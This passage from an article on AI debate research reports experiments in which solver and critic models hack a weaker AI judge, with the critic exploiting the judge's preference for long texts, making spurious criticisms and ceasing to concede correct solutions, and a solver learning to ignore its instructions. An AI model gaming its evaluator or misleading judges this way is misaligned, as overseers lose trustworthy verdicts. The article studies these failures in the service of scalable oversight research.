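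Further tests made the judge much weaker by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver then hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. A reply may therefore be useful in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found it unnecessary for judging finished answers.

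Other remedies failed. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF, led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making the solver write in short numbered steps also reduced accuracy.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic could also hack the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. In a companion post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver's reward is always near zero and doesn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

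The researchers therefore asked the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points when it went over. These limits kept the game balanced, and accuracy was similar under all three. The critic still used bold type, capital letters and complaints about ambiguous wording, but those complaints seldom won it a majority of votes.

A limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error. In the loan example, the challenger could report in one sentence that adding the temple sentence caused 60 refusals and 20 approvals. It would need more room to explain why a chess club is a fair comparison and how it chose the test files. A judge who never reads that explanation may reject a sound objection or accept a badly designed test. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, and they want less restrictive ways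 to prevent it.

Telling the critic to be honest did not solve the problem. The researchers usually told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. The reward could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to a normal solver's.

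Another experiment suggests that the critic had more trouble persuading the judge than doing the mathematics. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded only for correct labels, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

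### Better solutions from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this exploitation got worse as training continued.

These two results can both be true. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to reject 80 per cent of right solutions and 98 per cent of wrong ones. A right solution earns 0.20 on average and a wrong one 0.02, so training still strongly favours right solutions. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would throw away four out of five right solutions.

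Whether this matters depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first response, so they can tolerate a critic that lies as long as the solver improves. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. A bank that wants to show debates to its loan officers can't tolerate a lying critic, because the officers would read the lies.

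Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two studies may come from their set-ups. Wells and colleagues limited the length of their model's reasoning and trained it on problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. It is also unclear how much it helps to train the critic. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic, but they cite work by Gould and colleagues in which optimising the critic added little.

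### From mathematics to contested decisions

These experiments are good evidence that a critic can slow judge hacking on problems with definite answers. They are much weaker evidence about loans, where a convincing argument may not rest on anything the judge can calculate. In such cases, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

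Mathematics may have been harder for debate than a loan file would be in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. The post by Elasky and colleagues describes models that got correct answers through nonsensical steps, so valid criticism of those steps was a poor guide to the verdict. A dispute over whether the temple sentence changed a decision is simpler, because a rerun gives direct evidence about the answer.

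The AI judges are also imperfect substitutes for people. The judge and debaters in the 2026 experiments came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots that a person lacks. People have blind spots of their own, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments the same debates affected human and AI judges differently. A critic trained against an AI judge might therefore learn tricks that fail on a loan officer, or never learn to make the argument the officer would need.

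A prejudiced judge would cause a different problem. If the judge sees temple attendance as a sound reason to refuse a loan, the critic gains nothing by revealing that it influenced the solver's decision. The solver still gets its reward, so training does not discourage the bias. Kenton and colleagues could find the judge's mistakes afterwards by checking an answer key, but the bank would have only the judge's approval.

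If the bank already suspects a bias, it can train against it without relying on a judge by rewarding the model for treating both files in a paired test alike. But no such test can establish whether debts at 38 per cent of income are too high, so a model trained on a judge's verdicts would learn that judge's view, prejudices included.
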